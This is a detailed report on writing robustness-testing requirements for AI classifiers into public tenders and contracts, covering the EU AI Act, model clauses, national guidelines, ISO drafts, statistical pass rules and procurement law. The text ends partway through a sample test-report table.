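The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists two other provisions of the same act that deal with testing. One sets up a task force to create isolated computing environments for experiments with AI. The other prohibits eliminating certain teams that probe the department's cyber defences during operational tests, unless the defence secretary first gives Congress a certification. Congress passed that protection about seven months after the cuts to the Pentagon's test office, but it covers cyber testing and not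 the accuracy of AI models on degraded inputs.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes suppliers responsible for robustness, whether their customers are public or private. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and security for as long as they are in use. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings.

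The Act treats some systems as high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because they are used in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A police face-matching system or a hospital's sepsis model would probably be high-risk. It is less clear whether a road-damage classifier would be, and if it is not, Article 15 does not apply to it.

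Article 15 does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law changes the timetable for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards.

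Those standards matter because the Act does not define robustness or specify how much is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" seem to set different levels. They resolve the conflict by reading the second, stricter phrase as an explanation of the first. Even so, the required level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain. Two suppliers could therefore apply the same article to similar products and choose different thresholds.

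The article also separates robustness from cybersecurity, which a buyer might think of as one subject. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty mainly concerns unintended causes, while deliberate manipulation comes under cybersecurity. On that reading, an average curve for motion blur would be evidence of robustness, and a worst-case curve for images altered to fool the classifier would be evidence of cybersecurity.

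Suppliers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but the paragraph requiring this does not mention robustness levels. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on unaltered and altered data, so the choice of accuracy metric also affects robustness results. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others.

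The classifier in the earlier example, which finds 80% of damaged stretches, is 93.5% accurate when 10% of photographs show damage. If heavy blur made it label every photograph as sound, it would find none of the damage but still be 90% accurate. A supplier could then report that accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points.

Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually settle such choices. For now, a curve would be good evidence that a supplier has met the duty, but the article does not require one.

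### The Commission's model clauses

Until Article 15 applies, a buyer that wants to require robustness has to do so in the contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides wording for this. The clauses are a working document without official status. They bind a supplier only if its contract includes them, and buyers use them at their own risk.

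Article 8 of the clauses repeats the Act's general duty and leaves the details to two annexes. Annex G contains only an instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy. Annex H contains an instruction for the buyer to describe the measures that will ensure robustness and security, followed by general wording about errors and attacks.

A buyer could complete both annexes as instructed and still have no robustness requirement it can check. Annex G would contain an accuracy level, perhaps only for ordinary photographs. Annex H would list measures the supplier takes, such as backup systems, but not how well the classifier then performs on blurred images. The buyer can avoid this by specifying a required accuracy for each test condition.

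Other parts of the clauses are more useful for robustness testing:

- The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and must test it in the buyer's own environment if asked.
- The technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure robustness, information about the test data, and signed and dated test reports.
- The instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy and robustness that the buyer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them.

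The requirement to list circumstances comes closest to requiring a curve of accuracy against severity. A supplier could meet it with either a sentence warning that blur may reduce accuracy or a table of accuracy at six severities. The clauses also don't specify who sets the thresholds for the tests before delivery, so the supplier may end up choosing them if the buyer doesn't settle the matter.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls Article 8 "an empty shell" because everything of substance is in the annexes, which are blank or nearly so. The Commission published a commentary with the 2025 version, but he finds it little help in filling in the annexes. He proposes a library of well-developed options for each annex, which would take significant investment.

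In an earlier post, from 2023, Sanchez-Graells explains why the blanks matter. A buyer without technical staff will probably let somebody else decide what it will accept, by copying in whatever technical standard exists, negotiating the content with the supplier, or asking bidders to propose their own terms. The few expert buyers who could write good annexes themselves need model clauses least. Sanchez-Graells calls the reliance on outside standards "regulatory tunnelling" and would prefer an independent authority that approves AI purchases and certifies the standards behind them.

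This criticism of Article 8 is fair, although the clauses on testing and documentation give a buyer more to work with than Article 8 alone. Some blanks are unavoidable because no single accuracy figure would suit both a tumour classifier and a pothole classifier. But the template could still list what a complete answer contains, such as the perturbations, the severities, the metric and the required result, which would help inexperienced buyers while leaving them to choose the numbers.

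A road agency whose classifier is not high-risk would probably start from the Commission's lighter set of clauses. When Sanchez-Graells reviewed the 2023 version, it had no default terms on corrective action, conformity assessment or audit. To add them, the agency would have to know the high-risk set well enough to borrow from it.

### Spain's guideline and Australia's standard

Spain's AI supervisory agency published a robustness guideline to explain what Article 15 means in practice (AESIA, 2025). The guideline, revised in December 2025, grew out of a pilot programme in which companies prepared for the Act. It is not legally binding, and AESIA offers it as guidance until the European standards are ready, including one on accuracy and robustness (provisionally numbered prEN 18229-2).

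Under the guideline, suppliers should decide how robust the system needs to be, choose metrics, run experiments and keep improving the system until it meets its targets. They should document the minimum acceptable value for each robustness metric and update the documentation after retraining the model or changing where it operates. They should also provide a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down if it can no longer guarantee those values. These recommendations go beyond a general duty because they give the buyer specific values to check.

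One of the guideline's examples is software that detects false reports to the police. The evaluator selects equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random and checks how the classifications change. The guideline doesn't ask for the test to be repeated at other levels, such as 1% and 10%, which would show how the results vary with the share of words changed. Random changes may also produce sentences that nobody would write, so a poor result could exaggerate the problem.

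An annex on test methods comes closer to a severity scale. According to the annex, formally testing an image model against water droplets on a lens requires a function that generates the droplets and has a parameter that can be varied within limits. But the annex's robustness metrics are largely ordinary performance measures, such as the F1 score. An evaluator can learn about robustness from these only by calculating them on both altered and unaltered data, and a supplier could report several metrics from the list without testing any degraded inputs.

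Australia's government standard is for agencies that use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* distinguishes what agencies must test from what they should test.

| | What the agency tests |
|---|---|
| Must | Response times, delays and resource use under various loads |
| Must | Safety measures, by feeding in incorrect or harmful inputs and causing faults deliberately |
| Must | Reliability of the output, over an extended period, in unusual cases and under extreme conditions |
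| Should | Resistance to attackers who try to break security and privacy measures |

Deliberate faults could include the failed tool calls that researchers use to test AI agents, so an agency buying an agent would have a clear reason to run such tests. The statement does not specify a fault rate, a severity scale, a pass mark or how agencies should report the results. An agency that buys its system will also need the supplier's cooperation for some of these tests, and has to secure it in the contract.

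Testing extreme conditions is also a poor substitute for testing the range in between. If the road agency tested A and B only at severities 0 and 5, it would find that A leads by 3 points on unaltered photographs and trails by 24 under the heaviest blur. If it then drew straight lines between those results, the classifiers would appear equally accurate at a severity of about 0.6, but they are equally accurate at 1.5 in the full set of measurements. For the blurrier mix, the agency would estimate B's overall lead at 2.9 points instead of 0.6.

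### ISO and IEEE standards

Technical standards are normally voluntary, but a contract can require a supplier to follow one. In the EU, a supplier that complies with a standard the Commission has approved for the AI Act is presumed to comply with the Act.

The most detailed text on robustness measurement is ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard covering statistical tests of neural networks. ISO, the international standards body, circulated it for comment in December 2025, when it could still change (ISO, 2025). The draft uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

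Under the draft, the organisation first specifies the perturbations the system has to withstand. It should describe their type, variability and intensity, and justify its choices. It must then set and justify thresholds before the assessment. During testing, it must examine each perturbation separately whenever possible, to determine how much each one reduces performance. In one of the draft's methods, the system counts as robust if performance drops by less than the threshold.

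Under this method, whether a classifier passes can depend on the severity tested. Suppose the road agency in the running example allows a drop of 10 percentage points. At severity 2, A has lost 7 points and B has lost 2, so both pass. At severity 3, A has lost 16 points and fails, while B has lost 5 and passes. Under the draft, the organisation chooses which severities to test. The agency would also need a minimum accuracy, since a classifier that is equally poor at every severity shows no drop.

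One example in the draft describes most of the steps for building a curve. To assess stability, the evaluator adds increasing amounts of random noise and checks whether the output stays the same. But the draft presents this only as a possible method, and a stable output can still be wrong. For deliberate attacks, the draft suggests measuring the error rate at one fixed maximum perturbation, which would give a single point on a worst-case curve.

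The draft also requires tests of "meaningful combinations" of perturbations, such as blur and low light together. With six perturbations at five severities each, there are 375 ways to combine two different perturbations. Each condition costs $4,000 to test for the AI agent in the earlier example, so testing all 375 would cost $1.5 million. The organisation would have to choose a few pairs of perturbations that are likely to occur together, and a buyer should ask how it chose them.

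The engineering association IEEE (2025) published a separate standard for the purchasing process, IEEE 3119-2025, in May 2025. Its abstract describes steps for defining the problem, preparing a solicitation, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The project's scope statement describes the standard as a set of definitions and a process model for government bodies. Such a process could help the road agency decide when to demand robustness evidence and who should review it, but the agency would need another source for the tests themselves.

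### How specific a standard can be

The table compares the texts that deal with testing or robustness directly.

| Text | Who has to follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | US federal agencies, with exclusions | General duty to test |
| Section 1533 | US Defense Department | Performance standards and test procedures, due in June 2027 |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | General duty to be robust |
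| EU model clauses | Suppliers whose contracts include them | General duty, plus documentation of robustness metrics |
| Spain's guideline | Nobody | Robustness measures with minimum values |
| Australia's Statement 28 | Government agencies | General duty to test, including under extreme conditions |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Robustness measures with thresholds set in advance |

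The binding texts are the least specific, and the two that call for measured thresholds are not binding by themselves. One explanation is that a useful robustness test depends heavily on the system and its setting. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that "robust" has no practical meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the intended use, the data and the type of model.

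Two published studies tested medical image classifiers for different risks. One tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in microscope slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, and tested it on images from the United States. Both classifiers use the same broad kind of neural network, but a standard that prescribed either test for all medical images would have missed the risk examined in the other study.

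The European Commission asked the standards bodies for specifications for particular domains where relevant, and at least a range of technical options that suppliers could choose from. In a report, the Commission's own research centre instead favoured a small number of general requirements that would also be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be that prescriptive and clear, and they doubted that ISO/IEC 24029-3 would provide enough detail for different settings. The draft that ISO circulated a month later supports the second doubt, because ISO tells organisations to base thresholds on the task, domain and context but gives no values.

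Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance. General standards would define terms and principles, while domain standards would list the relevant perturbations and link them to suitable tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of methods and benchmarks, and suppliers could add their experience to it between official updates.

Such a system would help a small buyer, but it would take a lot of work, and the existing programme is already late. The standards for the AI Act were due in April 2025, and AESIA was still waiting for the one on robustness that December. A repository open to suppliers' suggestions could also give them more influence over the tests, which is part of Sanchez-Graells's concern. The standards bodies would have to check that a supplier's proposed test does not simply suit its own product.

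A standard for road-damage software could list blur, wet surfaces and low light, and define severity levels that every agency could reproduce. Bidders could then prepare one set of results for many tenders. But the standard could not specify how often a particular agency's vans produce heavily blurred images, so each agency would still have to supply its own operating conditions and thresholds.

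## Writing the curve into a tender and a contract

If a tender asks only for "a robustness curve", each bidder can choose its own photographs, kind of blur and measure of performance. To get comparable curves, the road agency has to specify how the evaluator produces every point. To enforce a result, it also has to define a pass, given that chance alone can move a score by two points. In the running example, the winner depends on these choices. An 85% minimum at severity 3 excludes bidder A, a score based on clear photographs favours A, and a score weighted by the blurrier mix narrowly favours bidder B.

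### What the text has to fix

| Item | What the agency writes down | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Expected share of photographs at each severity, and how the agency measured it | Someone picks a mix that suits one product |
| Perturbations | Software, version, every parameter, image size and random seed | A bidder uses a gentler effect with the same name |
| Severity scale | Parameter value for each step from 0 to 5 | "Severity 3" means mild blur in one bid and heavy blur in another |
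| Metric | Accuracy and share of damage found, at the cut-off used in service | A bidder reports the measure that falls least |
| Threshold | Required value in each condition that has one | The parties argue afterwards about what was acceptable |
| Number of items | Photographs per condition, and how many show damage | A small sample produces a lucky pass |
| Repeats | Runs of each item, and how to combine them | A bidder reports its best run |
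| Confidence rule | Formula and confidence level | Nobody knows whether a narrow pass counts |
| System version | Checksum of the tested files, with the cut-off and settings | The supplier tests one version and delivers another |
| Data behind each point | Numbers right, wrong and declined, and the output for each item | A smooth line hides how few points anyone measured |

Image size belongs among the software settings because a blur 12 pixels long covers twice as much of the road in a photograph half as wide. Shrinking the photographs before blurring them therefore makes the test harder than shrinking them afterwards.

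The version record should also cover the hardware. According to ISO's draft standard, moving a neural network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and therefore its robustness. If the supplier runs the product on its own servers, the agency has no files to check, so it needs a fixed version number and the supplier's promise not to change the product without notice.

Some products refer photographs of poor quality to a person instead of classifying them. The ISO draft accepts such referrals as a way to achieve robustness, but they complicate the metric. If the agency leaves them out of the score, a supplier can raise its accuracy by referring all the hard photographs. Counting every referral as an error would penalise useful caution. A reasonable compromise is to allow referrals for a small share of photographs, such as 5%, and count any beyond that as errors.

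Bidders also need to be able to price the requirement, so the agency can publish the perturbation code and a few hundred practice photographs that are not in the hidden test set. A bidder can then estimate its product's curve and decide whether to improve the product, raise its price to cover the risk of failing, or not bid.

### Thresholds based on human performance

One way to set a threshold is to base it on how much degradation people can tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how far images can be degraded before people make more mistakes, and required image classifiers to maintain their performance up to that point.

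They did not measure severity by software settings, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides them. They used a measure of visual change instead:

Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how good an altered image looks compared with the original. Δ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the quality falls. The measure suits blur, noise and changes in brightness or contrast, but not every kind of perturbation.

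To choose perturbations, Hu and colleagues checked 50 image transformations from two software collections against a list of computer-vision hazards. They judged 45 relevant to safety and tested eight: defocus blur, frost, noise, compression, and changes in brightness, contrast and two aspects of colour.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's crowd-work platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers across all transformations. No one saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δ and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals.

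People coped with defocus blur up to a Δ of 0.98, but with one of the colour changes only up to 0.48. The limits also depended on the images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, and for compression it was 0.94 and 0.60 respectively. A road agency therefore can't copy these limits and would have to run its own experiment, preferably with road engineers.

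Within the human limit, Hu and colleagues require a classifier to be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. They also require its answers on altered pictures to match its answers on the originals as often as they do when the change is tiny. This consistency check needs no labels, but like other measures of stability, it cannot replace the accuracy requirement.

The evaluator estimates the drop in accuracy, d, and its standard error, s. The classifier passes if

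d + 1.645 s ≤ 0,

which gives 95% confidence that there is no drop. None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement at that level of confidence. They put this down to training data that did not cover the full range of changes people tolerate.

The rule is also extremely strict. The classifier ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass with that standard error, it would have had to score about one point higher on noisy pictures than on the originals, which was impossible because it was already 99.5% accurate on those. A contract should allow some loss. With an allowance of 2 points, ResNet-50 would pass, because the upper confidence bound on its loss is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points.

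The human limit also depends on the design of the experiment. With fewer participants, a real drop in human accuracy is harder to detect, so the measured limit rises and the test becomes stricter for the machine. Showing each picture for longer would probably also raise the limit, and road engineers normally look at a picture for more than a fifth of a second.

A human limit may also have little to do with what the agency needs. If engineers still recognised damage reliably at severity 4, and the agency therefore demanded 85% accuracy there, it would have to reject both bidders, since A scores 66% and B 82%. The limit is most useful as an upper bound on what to demand, because it makes little sense to reject a classifier for missing cracks that no engineer could see in the same photograph.

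### Thresholds based on present practice or tolerable loss

The agency could instead base the floor on the measured accuracy of its existing process. If, for example, its inspectors correctly classify 85% of photographs at severity 3, a floor of 85% ensures that the new system is no worse at that severity. This floor is easy to explain to bidders and the public. But it carries over any weakness in the present service, and it can be too strict if the classifier is much cheaper and the agency could spend the savings on extra inspections.

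An agency can also base the threshold on how much loss it can tolerate. Suppose the vans take 100,000 photographs a year, a wrong answer costs $5 on average, and the agency can accept $55,000 a year in losses. It can then tolerate 11,000 errors, so it needs at least 89% accuracy over the year. In the blurrier mix, A's errors would cost about $53,200 and B's about $49,900, so both qualify.

This method sets one threshold for the whole year's photographs rather than one for each severity, which is an advantage when the agency cares about total cost. A floor at a single severity makes more sense when failures at that severity would be concentrated in the same places. For instance, if the blurriest photographs all came from the same rough rural roads, the average could be good even though people who use those roads got very poor service.

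However the agency chooses the threshold, it should check before the tender that at least one product can meet it. ISO's draft allows an organisation that set no threshold at the outset to base one on a system's measured performance. A public buyer can do something similar by testing several products during market research, as long as it does not set the threshold to match one of them.

### Allowing for chance

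At severity 3, A scores 79% and B 87%. With a floor of 85%, A fails and B passes if the agency simply compares the scores. But B's score is an estimate from a sample, and its true accuracy could be below 85%. A stricter rule requires the lower one-sided 95% bound to clear the floor. With measured accuracy a and n photographs, the bound is

a − 1.645 √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 1,225 photographs, B's bound is 85.4%, so B passes. With 300 photographs and the same 87% score, the bound is 83.8% and B fails. The agency must therefore publish the sample size along with the threshold, because together they determine how far above the threshold a bidder has to score.

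The agency could also put the burden of proof on itself and reject a bidder only when the upper bound, calculated with a plus sign, is below the floor. The table shows how often a classifier would pass under each rule if tested on 1,225 photographs.

| True accuracy | Score at least 85% | Lower bound at least 85% | Upper bound at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 17% | Under 1% | 76% |
| 85% | 50% | 6% | 96% |
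| 87% | 98% | 66% | Nearly 100% |

Under the lower-bound rule, a supplier whose product has a true accuracy of 87% has a one-in-three chance of failing. It will raise its price to cover that risk or decline to bid. Testing on about 2,500 photographs would give it a 90% chance of passing and add roughly $2,550 in labelling costs, a small expense if it keeps a good supplier in the competition.

The formula above is less reliable for small samples and high scores. For an agent that completes 90 of 100 tasks, it gives a lower bound of 85.1%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable in such cases, gives 84.0%. The same result would pass by one method and fail by the other, so the tender has to name the method. With 1,225 photographs, the two methods differ by only about 0.1 percentage points for B. If an agent repeats each task, the evaluator should calculate the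 error from the task averages, because eight runs of one task are not eight independent tasks.

### Thirty conditions at once

Suppose the agency applies the lower-bound rule to all 30 perturbed conditions (six perturbations at five severities). If the results were independent, a classifier with a true accuracy of 87% in each condition would almost never pass all 30. Even a classifier with a 98% chance of passing each condition would pass all 30 only 55% of the time. The conditions share the same photographs, so the results are correlated and the real odds are better, but a sound product could still easily fail at least one.

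Making each test stricter, as statisticians often do when there are many, would make matters worse here. Dividing the 5% error rate by 30 raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.645 to about 2.94 and lowers B's bound to 84.2%, so B fails. The agency doesn't need the correction for its own protection either, because a product that is truly below the floor in one condition has only about a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most that chance of passing the whole test.

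The correction does make sense under the upper-bound rule, where the agency has to prove a shortfall. A supplier exactly at the floor in all 30 conditions would have up to a 79% chance of being rejected by bad luck. Dividing the error rate by 30 reduces that chance to about 5%.

The agency can avoid most of the problem by setting fewer floors. Accuracy normally falls as severity rises, so a product that meets the floor at severity 3 should also meet it at severities 1 and 2. Setting one floor for each perturbation leaves six decisive conditions. The agency can count the other results towards a score or use them to reject only clearly poor products.

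If a rule allows any two failures out of 30, a bidder could pass despite failing in the two conditions the agency's vans meet most often. The agency also needs to set a limit on second attempts in advance. If a bidder just below the floor can take the test twice on fresh photographs, its chance of wrongly passing rises from about 5% to nearly 10%.

### A minimum requirement or an award criterion

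A minimum requirement excludes any bidder that fails it, however good the rest of the offer is. In the sharper mix, only 5% of photographs are at severity 3 or above, and A is 1.9 percentage points more accurate over the year. A minimum at severity 3 would still exclude A and leave the agency with the less accurate product. It would also leave B without competition if nobody else had bid. A minimum gives bidders no reason to exceed it.

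With an award criterion, strong results in common conditions can make up for weak ones in rare conditions. The agency can score each bidder by

E = Σₛ wₛ aₛ and Points = 100 × (E − 85)/10,

where wₛ is the share of photographs at severity s, aₛ is the bidder's accuracy there in percent, and E is its expected accuracy over the year. A bidder gets no points at 85% or below and 100 at 95% or above.

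| Basis of the score | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred photographs only | 100 | 70 |
| Sharper mix | 82.3 | 63.7 |
| Blurrier mix | 43.6 | 50.2 |

If the two bids cost the same, the agency could therefore pick the winner by setting the mix of blur levels after seeing the curves. To prevent this, it should measure the blur in its own photographs and publish the share at each level before bids arrive.

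The range of the quality scale matters too. Suppose quality counts for 30% of the award and price for 70%, with price points equal to 100 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's price. In the blurrier mix, B could charge up to 2.9% more than A and still win. If the quality scale ran from 0% to 100% accuracy instead, B could charge only 0.3% more, even though the measurements and published weights are the same.

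The agency can make this trade-off more explicit by converting errors into money. At $5 an error and 100,000 photographs a year, B's advantage in the blurrier mix is worth about $3,300 a year, or $16,500 over five years. The agency would then choose B if its total price was less than $16,500 above A's. In the sharper mix, A's advantage would be worth about $9,300 a year.

B leads by only 0.66 percentage points of accuracy in the blurrier mix. If the classifiers disagree on at least 8% of the photographs at each severity, the margin of error on that lead is at least 0.9 points. The tender could state that a lead within its margin of error counts as a tie, so that price decides. Otherwise, chance results on a few photographs could decide the award.

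A buyer can sensibly combine a low floor, which excludes products nobody would want, with a weighted score above it. For example, a floor of 75% at severity 3 would keep both bidders in the competition, since the lower bound of A's 79% is about 77%.

### Legal limits in the EU

*Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) is the main EU law on public purchasing. Article 42 lets buyers describe what they want in terms of performance, if the parameters are precise enough for bidders to understand the contract and for the buyer to award it. A required accuracy at a defined severity can meet that test, but "robust to poor image quality" is probably too vague.

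Specifications must also give suppliers equal access and must not create unjustified obstacles to competition. A test on photographs that bidder A had already used for training would favour A. If A advised the agency on its severity scale, Article 41 requires the agency to give the other bidders the relevant information and enough time to prepare their bids. The agency may exclude A only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment. If the agency later changes the tender documents significantly, for example by redefining severity 3, it must extend the deadline.

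Proportionality is a general principle of EU procurement law, and it limits how much evidence the agency can demand. Article 42 makes the requirement explicit for specifications that cover how a supplier makes or provides a product, such as its training method. These must be linked to the subject of the contract and proportionate to its value and objectives. For a $50,000 contract, the agency would struggle to justify making each bidder label 37,975 field photographs at a cost of $75,950.

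The directive generally forbids specifications that name a make, source or process in a way that favours or eliminates certain firms. A buyer may name one if it cannot otherwise describe the contract precisely, but must then add "or equivalent". According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU court clarifies technical specification rules*, the EU's Court of Justice treats this as one of two exceptions to the ban. Naming NRTK as the blurring software would specify a test tool rather than the product being bought, but a cautious agency would still publish the blur formula and settings and let bidders prepare with any software that gives equivalent images.

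Under Article 44, the agency may ask for a test report from an accredited laboratory, but it must accept reports from equivalent laboratories. It must also accept other suitable proof, such as the manufacturer's technical file, from a bidder that could not get a report in time through no fault of its own. The bidder must still prove that its product meets the requirement. A report of tests on clear photographs would not prove that a product meets a requirement set at severity 3, but a report of tests with the same strength of blur, the same metric and a large enough sample might. If the agency tests every bidder's product on the same hidden photographs, it has less need to decide which outside reports are equivalent.

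Article 67 of the directive sets the rules for award criteria. They must relate to what the buyer is purchasing, so points for accuracy on blurred road photographs are easier to defend than points for a high rank on a general image benchmark. Criteria must not give the buyer unrestricted freedom of choice, and they must come with specifications that let the buyer verify bidders' claims. A criterion such as "Robustness: 20 points, at the panel's discretion" would risk breaking both rules. The buyer must publish the relative weight of each criterion, or a range for it. If it has objective reasons for not giving weights, it must list the criteria in order of importance.

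These rules may change. *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* announces the European Commission's September 2026 proposal for a single procurement regulation. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* reports that quality would have to account for at least 30% of the score unless a buyer could explain why not. The *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* lists technical characteristics and functional merits among the possible quality criteria, so a robustness score should qualify.

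### The US counterparts

Title 41 of the US Code, which governs purchasing by most civilian federal agencies, imposes similar limits. A solicitation may include restrictive conditions only to the extent that the agency's needs or the law require them. In a competition between proposals, the solicitation must state the significant evaluation factors and their relative importance, and the agency must evaluate proposals only on those factors. The agency can describe relative importance in words instead of publishing numerical weights, but publishing them would make a dispute less likely if the mix of severities could decide the award. The Defense Department, the Coast Guard and NASA buy under Title 10, which has similar rules. States and counties have their own purchasing laws.

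The Executive Office of the President's memo M-25-22 also strongly encourages performance-based purchasing, in which an agency states the result it wants and leaves the method to the supplier. A curve requirement fits this approach because the agency can demand 85% accuracy at severity 3 without saying how to achieve it. The memo recommends a surveillance plan that sets out how the agency will check performance during the contract, and the agency can settle parts of that plan with the supplier. Negotiation could improve the schedule for retests, but changing the award thresholds after bids arrive would be unfair to the losing bidders.

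### Acceptance of the delivered version

Under the European Commission's model clauses, the supplier must test the system first, and delivery occurs when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready for use. A road agency should add a separate acceptance date, on which the evaluator confirms that the delivered version has passed. Payment, the warranty period and the retirement of the old process can then depend on that date.

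The acceptance test can reuse the award test's settings with fresh photographs. If B passed the award test with a true accuracy of 87%, it has a one-in-three chance of failing an identical acceptance test by bad luck. The agency can reduce this risk by using a larger sample, or by applying the lower-bound rule before the award and the upper-bound rule at acceptance. Suppliers will want to know which rule applies before they set their prices.

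### Retests after updates

The model clauses require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" and allow an extra audit. But the definition excludes changes that the supplier foresaw in its initial assessment, so a supplier that planned from the start to retrain its classifier every three months could argue that retraining never counts. The agency's contract should therefore list the events that require a retest: new model weights, a new cut-off, a change in how the software prepares images, or a move to different hardware. The agency should also retest after changing its own cameras.

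M-25-22 advises agencies to consider requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI features. The notice period has to be long enough to run the test. An artificial test on existing photographs could take only days, so 30 days' notice would normally be ample.

The evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same photographs. If they disagree on 4% of 1,225 photographs, the one-sided margin on a measured drop is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for B's accuracy alone at severity 3. The agency can therefore detect a smaller loss than by checking only whether the new version meets the floor. It should compare each update with the version it first accepted. If the contract instead allows a 2-point drop from the previous version, three updates could each lose 1.5 points, for a total loss of 4.5 points.

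For a system that keeps learning in use, ISO's draft requires tests on both the new and the previous data. Otherwise a classifier could learn to recognise damage on concrete and get worse on asphalt without anyone noticing. The draft also requires regular tests on representative data from actual use. These tests must use the same thresholds as before, and their frequency must be based on the risk.

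The right to return to an older version is of little use if that version no longer runs. The contract should require the supplier to keep it available, with its settings and supporting software, for a fixed period. It should also specify who must reprocess the photographs that the faulty version classified, because restoring the older version won't identify the potholes the faulty one missed.

### Payment during service

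Routine retests need a different burden of proof from the award. If the agency tested B on fresh photographs every quarter and withheld money whenever the lower bound fell below 85%, a product with a true accuracy of 87% would pass all four tests in about one year out of five. If the agency withheld money only when the upper bound fell below 85%, that product would almost never lose money, and a product that had fallen to 82% would still fail about 87% of the quarterly tests.

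The contract should also separate the supplier's risk from the agency's. If rougher roads shift the agency's photographs from the sharper mix to the blurrier one, A's overall accuracy falls from 93.2% to 89.4% even though its classifier hasn't changed. A payment tied to overall accuracy would penalise the supplier for the state of the roads. If the payment is tied to accuracy at fixed severities instead, the supplier is responsible for the product and the agency for its operating conditions.

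The agency can base a payment reduction on its estimated loss. If a faulty update lowered accuracy by 3 points at every severity, the agency would have 3,000 more errors a year, or $15,000 at the assumed $5 each. A reduction of that size is easier to defend than an arbitrary penalty, and small enough for bidders to price. A persistent failure needs a stronger remedy. Under the model clauses, the buyer sets a reasonable period for correcting defects found in an audit, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default.

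M-25-22 advises agencies to check whether the metric behind any financial incentive reflects the outcome they want. A bonus for overall accuracy might reward a supplier whose system raises fewer false alarms but misses more damage.

### A specimen clause and report

The following text is an illustration, not legal advice, and all its numbers are assumptions. It covers motion blur only.

> 1. **Test.** The evaluator runs the product on 1,225 hidden photographs from the agency's vans, each 1,920 pixels wide, at the cut-off declared in the bid. Severities 0 to 5 are blurs of 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 pixels. Annex 1 gives the formula, code version and random seeds.
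> 2. **Minimum.** At severity 3, the lower one-sided 95% bound on accuracy, calculated as in Annex 2, must be at least 85%. If the product declines more than 5% of the photographs, those above 5% count as errors.
> 3. **Score.** The agency weights accuracy at severities 0 to 5 by 50, 20, 12, 10, 5 and 3%. It awards no points at 85%, 100 points at 95%, and points in proportion between them.
> 4. **Acceptance.** The first payment falls due when the delivered version meets the minimum in paragraph 2 on fresh photographs.
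> 5. **Updates.** The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, cut-off, image processing or hardware. It may release the change only if the evaluator is 95% confident that accuracy at severities 0 and 3 is no more than 2 points below that of the accepted version.
> 6. **Rollback.** The supplier keeps the accepted version available throughout the contract and restores it within two working days if the agency asks.
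> 7. **Service.** The agency may retest every quarter. If the upper one-sided 95% bound at severity 3 is below 85%, the supplier has 60 days to correct the product, and the agency withholds 10% of the fee until the supplier does so.

The report for bidder B could look like this. The evaluator would attach the product's output for every photograph, so that someone else could recalculate the figures.

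| Severity | Right, of 1,225 | Declined | Accuracy | Lower bound | Damage found, of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,127 | 0 | 92% | 90.7% | 98 |
| 1 | 1,115 | 0 | 91% | 89.7% | 96 |
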